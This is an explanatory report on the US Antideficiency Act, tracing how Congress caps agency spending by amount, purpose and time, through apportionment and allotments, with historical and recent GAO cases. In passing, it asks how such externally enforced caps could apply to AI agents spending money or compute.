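# Appropriations Ceilings and the US Antideficiency Act as Externally Enforced Spending Caps

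## How the US Congress limits spending and why it passed the Antideficiency Act

The Antideficiency Act is a group of US federal provisions that forbid government officials to spend money, or commit the government to spend it, before Congress has provided it or beyond the amount provided. They also forbid officials to accept most unpaid work, and to exceed the smaller shares into which the president's budget office and their own agency divide the money. The Act is the only federal fiscal statute that carries both civil and criminal penalties, according to *Testimony before the Subcommittee on Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2019) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress.

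Congress had to give large sums to departments it did not fully trust, and those departments could run up bills that somebody then had to pay. The Act is of interest outside public accounting because anyone who has to cap such a spender faces the same problem.

### One purchase, from law to payment

Suppose Congress passes a law letting a weather office spend up to $1 million on running expenses in the fiscal year that begins on October 1. This law is an appropriation, which lets an agency commit and pay public money for stated purposes, up to a stated amount, within a stated time. No cash moves to the weather office when the law passes. *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* (Stiff, 2020), a report written for members of Congress, explains that an appropriation is legal authority to commit the government and then draw on the Treasury. It does not usually set aside specific money.

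In March an official signs an order for a $4,000 rain gauge. The signature creates an obligation, a commitment that makes the government legally liable to pay. The supplier delivers the gauge in April, and the Treasury's payment in May is the expenditure.

The cap applies in March. If this is the office's first purchase of the year, it now has $996,000 left to commit, although the full $1 million is still in the Treasury. If the office had only $3,000 uncommitted, the official would break the law by signing, even with a firm plan to find the other $1,000 before the bill arrived. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006), the standard manual, likens the appropriation to a bank balance that must cover the full cost of a purchase before anyone commits to it.

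The official must also check availability, meaning whether the law allows the office to use this appropriation for this expense, judged by purpose, time and amount. A rain gauge is plainly a running expense of a weather office, but a new headquarters probably is not. The office cannot use the old year's money for an order signed on the following October 2. After an appropriation expires, the agency has five more fiscal years to settle old obligations from it but may not take on new ones, according to the Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress. The office may therefore order a gauge in September for that year's work and pay for it in December.

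One practical reason to apply the limit when an official signs a contract is that the supplier has already done the work by the time the bill arrives. Refusing to pay then punishes a supplier who kept the bargain. Congress learned this over several decades of receiving bills for work already done.

### Who sets the limit and who checks it

Congress's limit on spending rests on the Appropriations Clause of the Constitution, which lets money leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". This gives Congress alone access to public money. Stiff points out that the Clause appears among the Constitution's restraints on government, not in its list of Congress's powers. The drafters drew on a looser English arrangement. Parliament had asserted its control over public money in 1689, but it then granted monarchs revenues that could last a whole reign, which gave them considerable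 independence. A US president has no such income. The president can sign or veto an appropriation, like any other law, but cannot enlarge it.

Six bodies help make a cap work, and some are closer than others to the official who signs the order.

| Body | Its part | Outside the spending agency? | Outside the executive branch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Sets the amount, purpose and period, and alone can raise the limit | Yes | Yes |
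| Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office | Divides appropriations by period or activity, a step known as apportionment | Yes | No |
| Treasury | Holds the money and pays it out | Yes, except for its own spending | No |
| The agency | Divides its money among its units, signs contracts, keeps the count and reports its own violations | No | No, in most cases |
| GAO | Audits, issues legal decisions and receives copies of violation reports | Yes | Yes |
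| Department of Justice | Advises agencies on the law and can prosecute officials | Yes, except for its own spending | No |

The agency row is qualified because the Act also binds offices outside the executive branch, including the Capitol Police and the Administrative Office of the US Courts.

OMB is outside the agencies whose spending it limits. The Justice Department's *Obligating Carryover Funds in Violation of OMB Zero-Dollar Apportionment Rule* (2016) dealt with money left over from earlier years for which an agency had not requested an apportionment in time. OMB's rules set the apportionment for such money at zero, and the opinion concluded that the agency could not lawfully spend any of it. But OMB works for the same president as the agencies, and it can also allow spending that the law forbids. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress authorized up to $10 billion in loan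 guarantees for airlines. The money to back them would become available only when the president sent Congress a request designating it as an emergency need. OMB released money, and the board in charge of the guarantees committed it, before the president had sent the request. GAO found that both OMB and the board had violated the Act.

GAO is further removed from the agencies because it belongs to the legislative branch, but it has less power to command them. It can investigate and publish a finding. If an agency then fails to report the violation within a reasonable period, GAO will notify Congress itself, according to *Antideficiency Act*, its public guide to the law. It cannot make the executive branch accept its reading of the law. The Justice Department's *Applicability of the Antideficiency Act to a Violation of a Condition* (2001) states that GAO's legal interpretations do not bind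 the executive branch, and the courts do not treat them as binding either. William Rehnquist, then a senior Justice Department lawyer, told a Senate hearing in 1971 that there had traditionally been "rivalry between the Comptroller General", who heads GAO, "and the Attorney General".

The Justice Department and GAO disagree about what happens when an agency ignores a spending ban that Congress has put in a general statute, as it sometimes does, rather than in the act that supplies the money. In the Justice Department's view, the agency breaks the law but not the Antideficiency Act, so the Act does not require it to tell Congress. GAO's *Antideficiency Act* (2009) rejected that view and asked agencies to report these cases too. Courts settle the disputes that reach them. In other cases, the Justice Department can prosecute officials, but it is part of the executive branch. GAO is independent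 of that branch and can mainly inform Congress and embarrass agencies.

### How agencies forced Congress to pay

The Appropriations Clause alone did not stop departments from overspending. Through much of the nineteenth century, departments that ran short of money asked Congress for more, and Congress nearly always provided it. Overspending that leaves the legislature little choice but to provide more money is called coercive deficiency.

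Typically, a department spent a twelve-month appropriation in the first few months, then kept hiring people and signing contracts. It then asked Congress for a further "deficiency" appropriation. By that time suppliers had delivered and employees had worked, so Congress had to either pay them or leave them unpaid and let the department's work stop. GAO describes these creditors as having at least a moral right to payment, and in some cases a legal one. Courts could be strict when there was no legal right. In *Bradley v. United States* (1878), a landlord whose lease promised $4,200 a year could recover only the $1,800 that Congress had appropriated for the third year. Congress was therefore often free to refuse deficiency requests, but it found refusing very hard.

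Saturno, who writes on the budget process for the Congressional Research Service, distinguishes two ways a department could produce this result. It could commit more than its appropriation, or it could stay within the appropriation for the moment but commit money so fast that it was bound to need more before the year ended. This difference mattered later because a ban on exceeding the yearly total covers only the first.

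Congress had tried other remedies before 1870. The Justice Department traces them to 1809, when members complained about the War and Navy departments and passed a law requiring officials to spend each sum only on the purpose for which Congress had voted it. The president could still move money between headings within a department. The law did not settle the matter, and in 1819 Henry Clay protested that officials were wresting control of the public purse from Congress daily. An 1820 law barred the main departments from making contracts unless they had legal authority or an appropriation large enough to fulfil them, with exceptions for food and clothing, but it did not settle the matter either.

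*The Anti-Deficiency Act (Revised Statutes 3679) and Funding Federal Contracts*, by the Army lawyers Hopkins and Nutt, recounts that Congress relaxed its controls to support the Civil War effort, and that the old practices returned and outlasted the fighting. In February 1868 Congress took away the president's power to transfer money between headings. That July it forbade officials to sign contracts for public buildings and improvements beyond the sum appropriated. Officials who knowingly did so faced up to two years in prison and a $2,000 fine. Hopkins and Nutt consider the coercive deficiency the only gap left after the February law.

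Most of this history comes from members of Congress, who had an incentive to blame the departments rather than their own estimates. Still, the repeated legislation is fair evidence that each earlier rule had failed.

### What each law added, from 1870 to 1950

The first version of the Antideficiency Act dates from July 12, 1870. It barred any department from spending more in a fiscal year than Congress had appropriated for that year, and from signing contracts for future payment beyond that amount. A colleague asked the sponsor, Representative Samuel Randall, why Congress needed such a clause when the rule was already law, and Randall replied, "Well they do not adhere to it."

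Departments did not adhere to the new version either, and its wording partly explains why. It applied to departments, so no individual was answerable. It had no penalty, although the law on public buildings passed two years earlier had included one. It also left open the second route to a deficiency, because a department that spent its full year's money by January had not yet exceeded its appropriation.

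In 1884 Congress faced a variant of this problem that involved no contract. The Interior Department's Indian Office had taken on temporary workers without the funds to pay them, and the workers brought their claim to Congress. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress paid, and in the same act generally prohibited "voluntary services" beyond those authorized by law. Some agencies had also been pressing junior staff to "volunteer" for overtime, which saved money at first but led to claims later. Without such a ban, an official who could not lawfully hire someone could accept the person's work anyway and leave Congress feeling morally obliged to pay for it. The ban's reach was uncertain because it was part of an appropriation for the Indian Office. In 1900 the Court of Claims held that it applied only to that office, but the Treasury's legal officer continued to apply it to the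 whole government.

By 1905 the deficiencies were still arriving. James Hemenway, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, described the trap exactly. Congress could in law refuse to cover a deficiency, but "after they are made it is very hard to refuse to allow them". The amendment of March 3, 1905 answered the known weaknesses together:

- It made the ban on voluntary services part of the Act, which ended the argument about the Indian Office.
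- It required departments to spread certain appropriations over the year, so that heavy early spending became a breach in itself.
- It punished individuals. Anyone who violated the section was to lose office at once, and could also face a fine of at least $100 or at least a month in prison.

Members said officials had ignored the old rule mainly because it carried no penalty. They also complained that officials spent money on things Congress had not approved. A Navy official had used maintenance funds to fit guns with two sights when Congress had authorized one, and a State Department official had used the printing budget for an unapproved book. They said such diversions were a large cause of the shortfalls because they used up money needed for approved work.

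The 1905 law let each department head decide how to spread the department's money over the year and also waive or change that division, so the person under the limit could lift it. Congress amended the law on February 27, 1906 to allow changes only in an extraordinary emergency or unusual circumstance that nobody could have foreseen when making the division. However, the department head still judged what counted as an emergency. An executive order of June 10, 1933 moved the power to the budget office that is now OMB. Control over the pace of spending, which Congress had first required some 28 years earlier, thus passed outside the agency.

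Congress rewrote the act in 1950, after the Second World War had made the government much larger and its accounts harder to follow. A House report called the existing text antiquated. The new version referred to any "officer or employee" instead of departments. It measured overspending against each single appropriation or fund instead of a fiscal year's appropriations, and it added the word "available", which has been central to many later disputes. It also replaced automatic dismissal with discipline that superiors could fit to the seriousness of the breach, and kept criminal punishment for knowing and willful violations. Presumably a rule requiring dismissal for any slip had been awkward to apply. Agencies now had to report certain violations to the president and Congress, so Congress no longer had to wait for a request for money to learn of them.

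This version of the Act is still in force, apart from small changes and a 1982 recodification that rearranged the text without altering its substance. The improved text did not immediately lead to more enforcement. In 1978, Hopkins and Nutt described the Act as "often cited but seldom invoked" until 1974, when violations came to light in the Army's procurement accounts. Army auditors and inspectors then began to find alleged violations of every kind, most likely because they had started looking for them, since the law had barely changed in the meantime.

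### Internal budgets and outside enforcement

An internal budget is a limit that the spending body sets, tracks and enforces itself. For example, an agency director might give each office a quarterly allowance that the director can revise by memo. Under outside enforcement, someone the spending body does not control enforces the limit. Whether an enforcer is outside depends on the body in question. OMB is outside the Department of Agriculture but inside the executive branch, whereas GAO is outside both.

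A limit can also be partly an external cap and partly an internal budget. The 1905 law required departments to divide up their money each year and made violations punishable by imprisonment, but the division worked much like an internal budget because the department head could waive it.

A spending cap can fail even when its enforcer is external. Throughout the nineteenth century, Congress was separate from the departments and had constitutional authority over their spending, yet it still paid when they overspent. It usually learned of the overspending after the commitments had been made, when it could refuse to pay only by hurting third parties. The later amendments tried to move the check earlier and make the official who caused a breach bear the consequences. The record of violations since then is mixed, so how much the amendments achieved has to be examined step by step. The question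 is what external enforcement achieves that a body's own budget does not, and how far the same design could hold AI agents to a cap when they have their own money or computing power to spend.

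## Setting the ceiling by amount, purpose and time

The Antideficiency Act's main ban, in section 1341 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, enforces the limits Congress writes into each appropriation. The Act sets no spending limit of its own, so how tight the limit is depends on how the appropriation is drafted. Clause (A) of the ban covers spending too much, and clause (B) covers committing money too early.

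### The wording of the ban

Clause (A) forbids an official to do the following:

- **"make or authorize"**: The ban covers both the official who signs an order and a superior who approves it.
- **"an expenditure or obligation"**: Signing and paying can each be a breach. An office that stays within its limit when it signs contracts can still break the law by paying out too much.
- **"exceeding an amount available"**: Officials must compare the cost with what they may lawfully use at that moment, which can be much less than the figure printed in the appropriation.
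- **"in an appropriation or fund"**: Each appropriation is a separate ceiling. A surplus in the building account does not excuse a shortfall in the account for running expenses.
- **"for the expenditure or obligation"**: The amount available depends on what the official wants to buy.

Because of this last phrase, a limit on totals also limits purpose and time. Suppose the weather office that bought the rain gauge still has $400,000 to commit for running expenses. All of it is available for another gauge this year, but the amount available for a new headquarters, or for a gauge ordered after the year ends, is zero. Any order for either would exceed that amount, so an official can violate the ban even with plenty of money in the account.

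Charging an expense to the wrong appropriation violates the Purpose Statute. It also violates the Antideficiency Act, but only if the agency had no other money it could lawfully have used.

Appropriations remain separate ceilings after they expire. Between March 2023 and June 2024, a payroll service paid $372,876 in back pay from the fiscal 2020 appropriation of the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over veterans' benefits. That appropriation didn't have enough money left, and the Department of Veterans Affairs reported a violation, according to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2026).

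Clause (B) forbids officials to involve the government in a contract or other obligation "before an appropriation is made unless authorized by law". The exception covers contract authority, which Congress sometimes grants to let an agency sign contracts before Congress appropriates the money to pay for them. Without contract authority, an official who signs in September for a purchase that depends on next year's appropriation breaks the law, even if Congress later provides the full amount.

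Both clauses are subject to exceptions in other laws. They also do not apply to corporations that receive money, other than paid-in capital, to make loans without making the US government liable. This exemption fits the Act's original purpose, since Congress does not have to pay a corporation's debts when the government is not liable for them.

### Choices in drafting an appropriation

When Congress writes an appropriation, it decides how finely to divide the money, whether to specify a dollar amount, and how long the agency has to commit the funds.

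| Choice | What Congress fixes | What it leaves uncapped |
|---|---|---|
| Lump sum for a broad purpose | The total | The amount for each activity within that purpose |
| Line items for named activities | The amount for each activity | The choice of projects within each line |
| Definite amount | A maximum in dollars | The later running costs of what the agency buys |
| Indefinite amount | The purpose, and sometimes a source of income or a formula | The total in dollars |
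| One-year money | The year in which the agency may make new commitments | The pace of spending within the year |
| Multi-year money | A longer period for new commitments | The amount for each year within the period |
| No-year money | The purpose, and usually the total | The date by which the agency must commit the money |

For fiscal 2000, Congress gave the Immigration and Naturalization Service $1,107,429,000 for salaries and expenses in five programs, including the Border Patrol, detention and inspections. By itself, that wording let the agency decide how much each program received. Congressional committees usually publish a more detailed breakdown of such a sum, but it binds the agency only if Congress puts it into the law.

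Congress can set separate ceilings by referring to another document, as it did for the Energy Department. GAO quotes a clause requiring the department to spend its money on the activities listed in the "Final Bill" column of a table in an explanatory statement. The clause turned the table's amounts from statements of intent into separate ceilings. According to E&E News' *DOE spent money not appropriated by Congress*, the department's fiscal 2026 budget request listed "enacted" amounts for 2025 that differed from the real ones by hundreds of millions of dollars across six offices. Because a wrong figure in a budget request is not itself overspending, GAO concluded that the department should report a violation to the extent that it had committed or spent more than Congress appropriated.

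Indefinite appropriations suit payments that Congress has already decided the government must make, such as tax refunds and most court judgments against it. Congress can also tie the amount to an agency's income. For example, it has let the State Department pay for consular services with surcharges on passports and immigrant visas, so the amount available rises and falls with the number of applicants. The Act still prevents officials from using such money for other purposes, but it cannot enforce a fixed total because Congress has not set one.

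A shorter period gives Congress more control because the agency has to request new funds sooner. But an agency with one-year money left in September has a reason to commit it before it expires. No-year money, which Congress usually grants with the words "to remain available until expended", has no such deadline, so Congress gives up some of its control. Agencies can keep using unspent multi-year and no-year money when their annual appropriations lapse because Congress has already appropriated it and it is still available (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

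Continuing resolutions, the temporary laws that fund agencies when Congress has not finished the regular appropriations, can shorten the period further. GAO has held that, unless Congress specifies otherwise, agencies can commit money from a continuing resolution only while the resolution is in effect, even if the previous year's act gave them longer. An agency used to two-year money may therefore have only a few weeks to commit it.

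### Caps and conditions inside an appropriation

Congress also places smaller limits inside appropriations acts. A cap limits how much an agency can spend on something, and a condition bars it from spending anything on a stated purpose. The law that gave the Immigration and Naturalization Service its $1.1 billion also barred the agency from paying any employee more than $30,000 in overtime during 2000.

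Suppose an official approved $31,000 in overtime for one employee while the agency still had hundreds of millions of dollars uncommitted. The official broke the $30,000 overtime cap, but whether the official also broke the Antideficiency Act depends on the meaning of "available". If it means "not yet committed", the official did not violate the Act, because the account had enough money. If it means "lawful to use", the official did violate it, because only $30,000 was available for that employee's overtime.

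The Justice Department called this a difficult question in its 2001 opinion and gave several arguments for reading the word as "not yet committed". Clause (B) is about timing, so clause (A) might be too, and forbid spending only after the money has run out. The Act's rules on spreading money over the year aim to prevent shortfalls, and a breach of the overtime cap need not cause one. Congress added the phrase "for the expenditure or obligation" only in 1982, when it recodified the statute without intending to change the law. As a general principle, courts should also resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favor of the accused.

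The department nevertheless concluded that "available" means lawful to use. If Congress had cared only about empty accounts, it would not have needed to add "for the expenditure or obligation". Congress also uses "available" to mean permitted in neighboring provisions, one of which makes appropriations unavailable for installing telephones in private homes, however much money the agency has. The department argued that the new words in the 1982 version confirmed what the law already meant, since the 1950 version of clause (B) had referred to appropriations made for a particular purpose. It did not consider the ambiguity serious enough to require the reading that favored the accused.

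The argument about 1982 is the hardest to dismiss, because the department's best textual evidence comes from an edit that was not supposed to change the law's meaning. But the history helps the department, because the complaints behind the 1905 amendment were about diverted money as well as exhausted accounts.

The department concluded that breaking a cap or condition in an appropriations act "generally" violates the Antideficiency Act. It made an exception for limits that would prevent another branch of government from carrying out its constitutional functions. It also suggested that when Congress bans a use of money mid-year, an agency might still be able to pay for work done before the ban.

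The opinion covered only limits in appropriations acts that apply to all of an agency's money. It left open whether the Act covers limits in other statutes, and the department has since said it does not. GAO applies a broader test. Under its *U.S. Department of Housing and Urban Development* (2019), an agency violates the Act if it commits more than the "legally available amounts", and GAO holds that a limit in any statute can reduce those amounts.

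If Congress puts the overtime cap in an appropriations act, both bodies agree that an agency that breaks it must report to the president and Congress, and that an official who knowingly and willfully breaks it risks a fine of up to $5,000 and up to two years in prison. If Congress puts the same cap in a permanent law on federal pay, neither the Act's reporting duty nor its criminal penalties apply under the Justice Department's view.

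Congress can avoid the dispute by putting the limit in an appropriations act, but such provisions normally expire with the act, so Congress has to renew them each year.

A condition can limit spending without naming a sum. Section 513 of a 2022 appropriations act restricted the Department of Homeland Security's use of money to reassign functions among its officers. The department's secretary signed a charter for a Disinformation Governance Board, which the department had no statutory authority to create. GAO found that the department used money for a barred purpose as soon as the secretary signed the charter, and therefore violated both section 513 and the Antideficiency Act.

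### Small limits on furniture and grants

Section 710, which Congress enacted in identical words for fiscal 2016 and 2017, limits spending on furnishing or improving a presidential appointee's office to $5,000. An agency may spend more only if it first notifies the appropriations committees of both houses. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) made three purchases for its secretary, who took office in March 2017, without notifying the committees of any of them.

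| Purchase | Date in 2017 | Cost | Running total | GAO's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden blinds | March and April | $4,160.81 | $4,160.81 | No violation |
| Dishwasher and water treatment system | November | $8,812.84 | $12,973.65 | Violation |
| Dining table, ten chairs and sideboard, with delivery and installation | December | $31,561.00 | $44,534.65 | Violation |

The limit covers an appointee's whole time in office, so after buying the blinds, HUD could spend only another $839.19 without notice. HUD acknowledged that both later purchases had required notice but said its staff had traditionally treated the replacement of damaged items as exempt. GAO found no such exemption in the text. HUD canceled the dining set in March 2018 at no cost to the government, but this did not undo the violation, which had occurred when HUD committed the money.

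The committees could not refuse the furniture under section 710, and HUD could have bought the same dining set lawfully by writing to them first. Congress wanted to know about the spending before it happened. Telling the committees would otherwise have been a courtesy, but Congress made the money unavailable until the agency gave notice, so spending it without notice could bring the Act's penalties.

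The National Science Foundation broke the same kind of limit during fiscal 2020 to 2022, when it spent $38,666.73 on remote communications equipment and other pandemic needs for its director's office. It described the upgrades as necessary, but the limit has no exception for that. Both agencies responded by writing procedures to track such spending. HUD admitted that it previously had none, which suggests that a limit this small is easy to break because nobody tracks spending against it.

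The Labor Department's case involved a limit on reprogramming, or moving money between activities within one appropriation. In fiscal 2017 the department could not add more than $500,000 or 10 percent, whichever was less, to an existing program without first notifying the appropriations committees. On September 25, 2017, five days before the fiscal year ended, it added $498,095 to a grant program that helps women enter apprenticeships and occupations where few women work.

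The sum was $1,905 below the dollar limit but more than 10 percent of the program's starting budget, which must therefore have been less than about $4.98 million. The department could have added the same amount to a $20 million program without giving notice. Staff may have checked the dollar limit and overlooked the percentage, but the department did not give that explanation when it reported the violation seven years later.

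Cases like these make up a substantial part of the reported violations. Of the nine reports that agencies sent to GAO in fiscal 2025, three concerned spending that breached statutory restrictions and another three concerned spending that exceeded available funds. The sample is small and GAO does not audit the reports, but they at least show that agencies have trouble complying with the conditions on their funds as well as the limits on the amount.

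### Emergency money spent before it was available

Under the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, Congress has in some years limited total discretionary spending, the part of the budget that it decides through annual appropriations. If appropriations exceed the limit, the president must order sequestration, which cancels enough money to remove the excess. In 1990 Congress added two clauses to section 1341 that forbid officials to commit or spend money that the law requires the president to sequester.

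Congress can spend more than the limit on emergencies, but only with the president's agreement. An appropriation effectively does not count toward the limit if Congress and the president both designate the money as an emergency requirement.

On March 15, 2025, the president signed the law that funded the government for the rest of that fiscal year. It included a net $12.4 billion in emergency money, available only if the president "subsequently so designates all such amounts" and sends the designations to Congress.

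On March 24 the president designated 16 appropriations and refused the other 11, which totaled nearly $3 billion. According to the White House's *Presidential Designation of Funding as an Emergency Requirement* (2025), he refused the 11 because he regarded them as the product of a 2023 "side deal" to evade the spending limits. In the accompanying memorandum, OMB's director, Russell Vought, wrote that none of the $12.4 billion was truly for emergencies. He still recommended designating the 16, which included rental assistance, prisoner detention and space exploration, and told the president that this money would be available immediately.

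Three days later the leaders of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2025), Republican Susan Collins and Democrat Patty Murray, objected in a letter to Vought that the president had to accept all of the emergency designations or none. They wrote that Congress had used the same or similar wording for decades, and that administrations of both parties, including the first Trump administration, had read it that way. A president who could choose among the designations would in effect have a line-item veto, the power to reject individual parts of a spending law. They warned that the partial designation also put the accepted money in doubt, including $8 billion for housing.

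OMB had itself once read the provision as all or nothing, but it told GAO that it had reconsidered, according to *On Paper, I Qualified* (Andreasen, 2026), a newsletter article on the dispute. OMB now took "all such amounts" to mean the full amount in whichever accounts the president chose to designate. Under this reading, the president could accept or refuse a whole account but could not accept only part of one.

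GAO rejected this argument on November 17, 2026. The law "does not give the President the authority to pick and choose", it wrote in a passage that Andreasen quotes, and "we cannot add words to an unambiguous statute". GAO's *Application of the Antideficiency Act* concludes that none of the money had become available, because the president had not designated all of it. The Justice Department, HUD and NASA had therefore violated the Act by committing and spending it. They had spent more than $9 billion, including $8 billion on HUD rental assistance.

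GAO's textual argument is stronger, because the clause identifies the amounts by what Congress designated in the act and does not mention a selection by the president. OMB's reading does give the word "all" an effect, since it rules out partial designations within an account. But OMB's earlier practice counts against that reading, although an agency may correct an interpretation it now thinks is mistaken.

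GAO's reading has a drawback too. If the president objects to a single item on the list, tenants can lose rental assistance that both Congress and the president want to provide. Congress accepted that risk to stop the president from choosing among its decisions.

GAO found that the amount available was zero because a condition outside the agencies' control had not occurred, although OMB had told the president that it had. GAO did not find that the agencies had spent more than Congress provided or used the money for the wrong purpose. Its ruling does not bind the executive branch, so OMB's reading may continue to guide agencies until Congress changes the wording or a court settles its meaning.

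## Dividing the ceiling among units and across the year

Even a yearly ceiling of the right size can fail if an agency commits the money too early or one unit takes too much of it. Suppose Congress gives an environment agency $120 million for one fiscal year to run three bureaus: Weather, Rivers and Coasts. If the agency commits $20 million a month from October, it will have nothing left by the end of March, halfway through the year. It has stayed within its appropriation, but Congress must either provide more money or let the work stop. One bureau can also use up money the others were counting on. If each bureau planned on $40 million and Weather commits $70 million, Rivers and Coasts have only $50 million between them.

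The Army National Guard had a problem of this second kind in fiscal 2021. Its units in the states, territories and the District of Columbia could commit bonus money from a central account without funding limits. Together they exceeded that year's $8.66 billion appropriation by $60 million and the next year's by $42 million, according to the Defense Department's letter to GAO.

Under the Act, OMB apportions an appropriation, usually by quarter or by project, and the agency then allots the apportioned money to its own units. An official who exceeds either the apportionment or the allotment violates the Act, even if most of the appropriation is still uncommitted.

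### Sections 1511 to 1517

The rules are in seven consecutive sections of the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* (2022). Section 1511 covers appropriated amounts, other funds, and contract authority. It exempts some farm price supports, both houses of Congress, and the same lending corporations that section 1341 exempts.

Section 1512 requires the official who apportions a one-year or multi-year appropriation to prevent spending "at a rate that would indicate a necessity" for more money before the period ends. No-year money has no such deadline, so the official apportions it for the most effective and economical use. The official can divide the money by time, by activity or by both, and must review the division at least four times a year. Money left over from one period carries into the next unless the official specifies otherwise.

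The same section lets the official hold back a reserve only to provide for contingencies, to keep savings from greater efficiency or changed needs, or where another law specifically allows it. Congress must receive a report of each reserve. Congress rewrote the clause on reserves in 1974, in the same act that restricted presidents' power to withhold money.

Section 1513 makes the president responsible for apportioning executive agencies' money, and in practice OMB does it. The courts apportion their own money, so for them this step is closer to an internal budget. An executive agency must send OMB its figures by the later of 40 days before the fiscal year begins and 15 days after the appropriation becomes law. OMB must respond by the later of 20 days before the fiscal year begins and 30 days after enactment.

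Section 1514 requires each agency head to issue regulations, subject to the president's approval, that keep spending within the apportionment and enable the agency head to identify who is responsible for any excess.

Section 1515 lists three cases in which an official may apportion money so fast that the agency will need more: pay raises granted under law, a new law that forces unplanned spending, and certain emergencies involving life, property or people's immediate welfare. In the last two cases, the official must immediately send Congress a detailed report. OMB's *Appendix H—Checklist for Funds Control Regulations* (2025) explains that the report only notifies Congress and does not let the agency use money that Congress has yet to provide.

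Section 1516 allows exemptions from apportionment for items such as interest on the public debt, tax refunds and matters that the president decides are confidential. Section 1517 forbids officials to make or authorize an obligation or expenditure that exceeds an apportionment or the amount permitted by the agency's fund-control regulations. The maximum criminal penalties are the same as for exceeding the appropriation.

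### What an apportionment contains

OMB's instructions to agencies are in its Circular A-11. OMB's *Section 120—Apportionment Process* (2025) describes four categories, which OMB can combine.

| Category | How OMB divides the money | Example for the $120 million agency |
|---|---|---|
| A | By quarter | $30 million a quarter |
| B | By program, project, activity or type of expense | $90 million for forecasting, $30 million for equipment |
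| AB | By quarter and project together | $5 million for equipment in the first quarter |
| C | Into future fiscal years | None, because this is one-year money |

A category C amount does not become available when the later year arrives, because OMB must first apportion it again.

A quarterly division can still let an agency commit all its money early. OpenOMB's *Office of Management and Budget*, a page on a site that the advocacy group Protect Democracy built from published apportionments, shows how OMB divided $144 million for its own account in fiscal 2025. It apportioned $65.3 million to the first quarter, $18.6 million to the second, $60.1 million to the third and nothing to the fourth. These amounts allowed OMB to commit the whole $144 million by the end of June, though any money left then would carry forward to the last quarter. OMB also set these limits for itself, so they were not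 imposed from outside the agency, as its apportionments for other agencies are.

Footnotes to the apportioned amounts can bind an agency as firmly as the amounts themselves. These footnotes have labels beginning with "A", while those labeled "B" are only informational. (The letters are unrelated to categories A and B.) An "A" footnote might withhold money until a particular event occurs, or let an agency use extra income without a new request. OMB warns that agencies' financial systems often do not include footnotes. A purchase can therefore pass the system's check and still violate the Act, so budget and purchasing staff have to know about the footnotes.

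OMB can change an apportionment during the year, but it cannot increase one for a quarter that has ended or make unlawful spending lawful. Under the circular, agency lawyers must resolve doubts about the amount or purpose of an appropriation, and OMB's approval of an apportionment does not mean that it agrees with them. The agencies that spent undesignated emergency money in 2025 therefore could not have relied on an apportionment alone.

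### Allotments and fund-control regulations

The agency head divides apportioned money into allotments, and units may divide these into suballotments. Officials who exceed either violate the Act. OMB calls the smaller shares below that level allowances and allocations. Exceeding one of these violates the Act only if the agency has adopted that rule in its regulations and OMB has agreed. An agency can therefore decide, within limits, how far down its hierarchy the federal penalties apply.

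OMB's checklist for the regulations has 13 items. The parts that do most to hold a share in place require the agency to:

- identify, by position, who controls funds and who investigates and reports violations
- issue each allotment in a formal document that gives the amount, source, period and responsible official
- keep total allotments within the apportionment, and total suballotments within each allotment
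- let only the authority that issued a share change it
- run an accounting system that records transactions against each limit and shows the balance left.

According to OMB's *Section 150—Administrative Control of Funds* (2025), the regulations take effect only to the extent that OMB approves them, and the agency must post them on its website. The agency should review them whenever it reorganizes, OMB changes its guidance, or agency staff violate the Act.

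An allotment is still close to an internal budget, because the agency sets it and can change it. But the agency must raise it before an official exceeds it. If the official exceeds it first, a later increase does not undo the violation, and the agency head must report it to the president and Congress.

### A radar order in December and in January

Suppose OMB apportions the environment agency's $120 million equally across the four quarters of the year. The agency gives Rivers more during the spring floods and Coasts more during the hurricane season. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

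| | Oct–Dec | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Rivers | 5 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 40 |
| Coasts | 15 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| **Apportionment** | **30** | **30** | **30** | **30** | **120** |

By December 10, Weather has committed $8 million, Rivers $4 million and Coasts $13 million, for a total of $25 million. An official in Weather then signs a $7 million order for a radar.

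| Limit | Amount | Committed, with the radar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation, section 1341 | $120 million | $32 million | Lawful, with $88 million left |
| First-quarter apportionment, section 1517(a)(1) | $30 million | $32 million | Exceeded by $2 million |
| Weather's first-quarter allotment, section 1517(a)(2) | $10 million | $15 million | Exceeded by $5 million |

The order is lawful under the appropriation but violates section 1517 twice. If the radar had cost $4 million, the agency's total would have been $29 million, within the apportionment. Weather would still have violated section 1517 by exceeding its allotment by $2 million. The agency could have prevented this violation by moving Coasts' spare $2 million to Weather before the official signed.

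To make the $7 million order lawful in the first quarter, the agency would have needed OMB to move $2 million from the second quarter to the first. The agency could then have given Weather that money and the $3 million that Rivers and Coasts had not used. Alternatively, the official could have waited until January 1, when the second quarter's money would have brought the total apportioned so far to $60 million and Weather's total allotment to $20 million. The same order would then have been lawful if nobody had signed anything else and the agency let unused allotments carry over.

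Smaller shares protect each bureau's money better, but they create more ways to break the law while the agency still has plenty left. Congress recognized this in 1956, when it told agencies to work toward financing each operating unit from a single share of each appropriation, set at the highest practical level. Splitting one limit among several AI agents involves the same trade-off.

### Two agencies without the apportionments they needed

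The Export-Import Bank is a federal agency that finances purchases of American exports. On September 26, 2019, its board approved a $5 billion direct loan for a liquefied natural gas facility in Mozambique. The bank's appropriation was large enough to cover the loan, but its apportionment was not. The bank had expected to request the apportionment and approve the loan in fiscal 2020, but the board voted earlier than planned, in the last days of fiscal 2019, before the bank had the apportionment. The bank reported a violation of $4.884 billion.

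A second gap involved government loans with a "negative subsidy", meaning that the government expects to gain from them overall. The bank transfers that expected gain to a separate account. This transfer also needed an apportionment, but the bank had historically not requested one.

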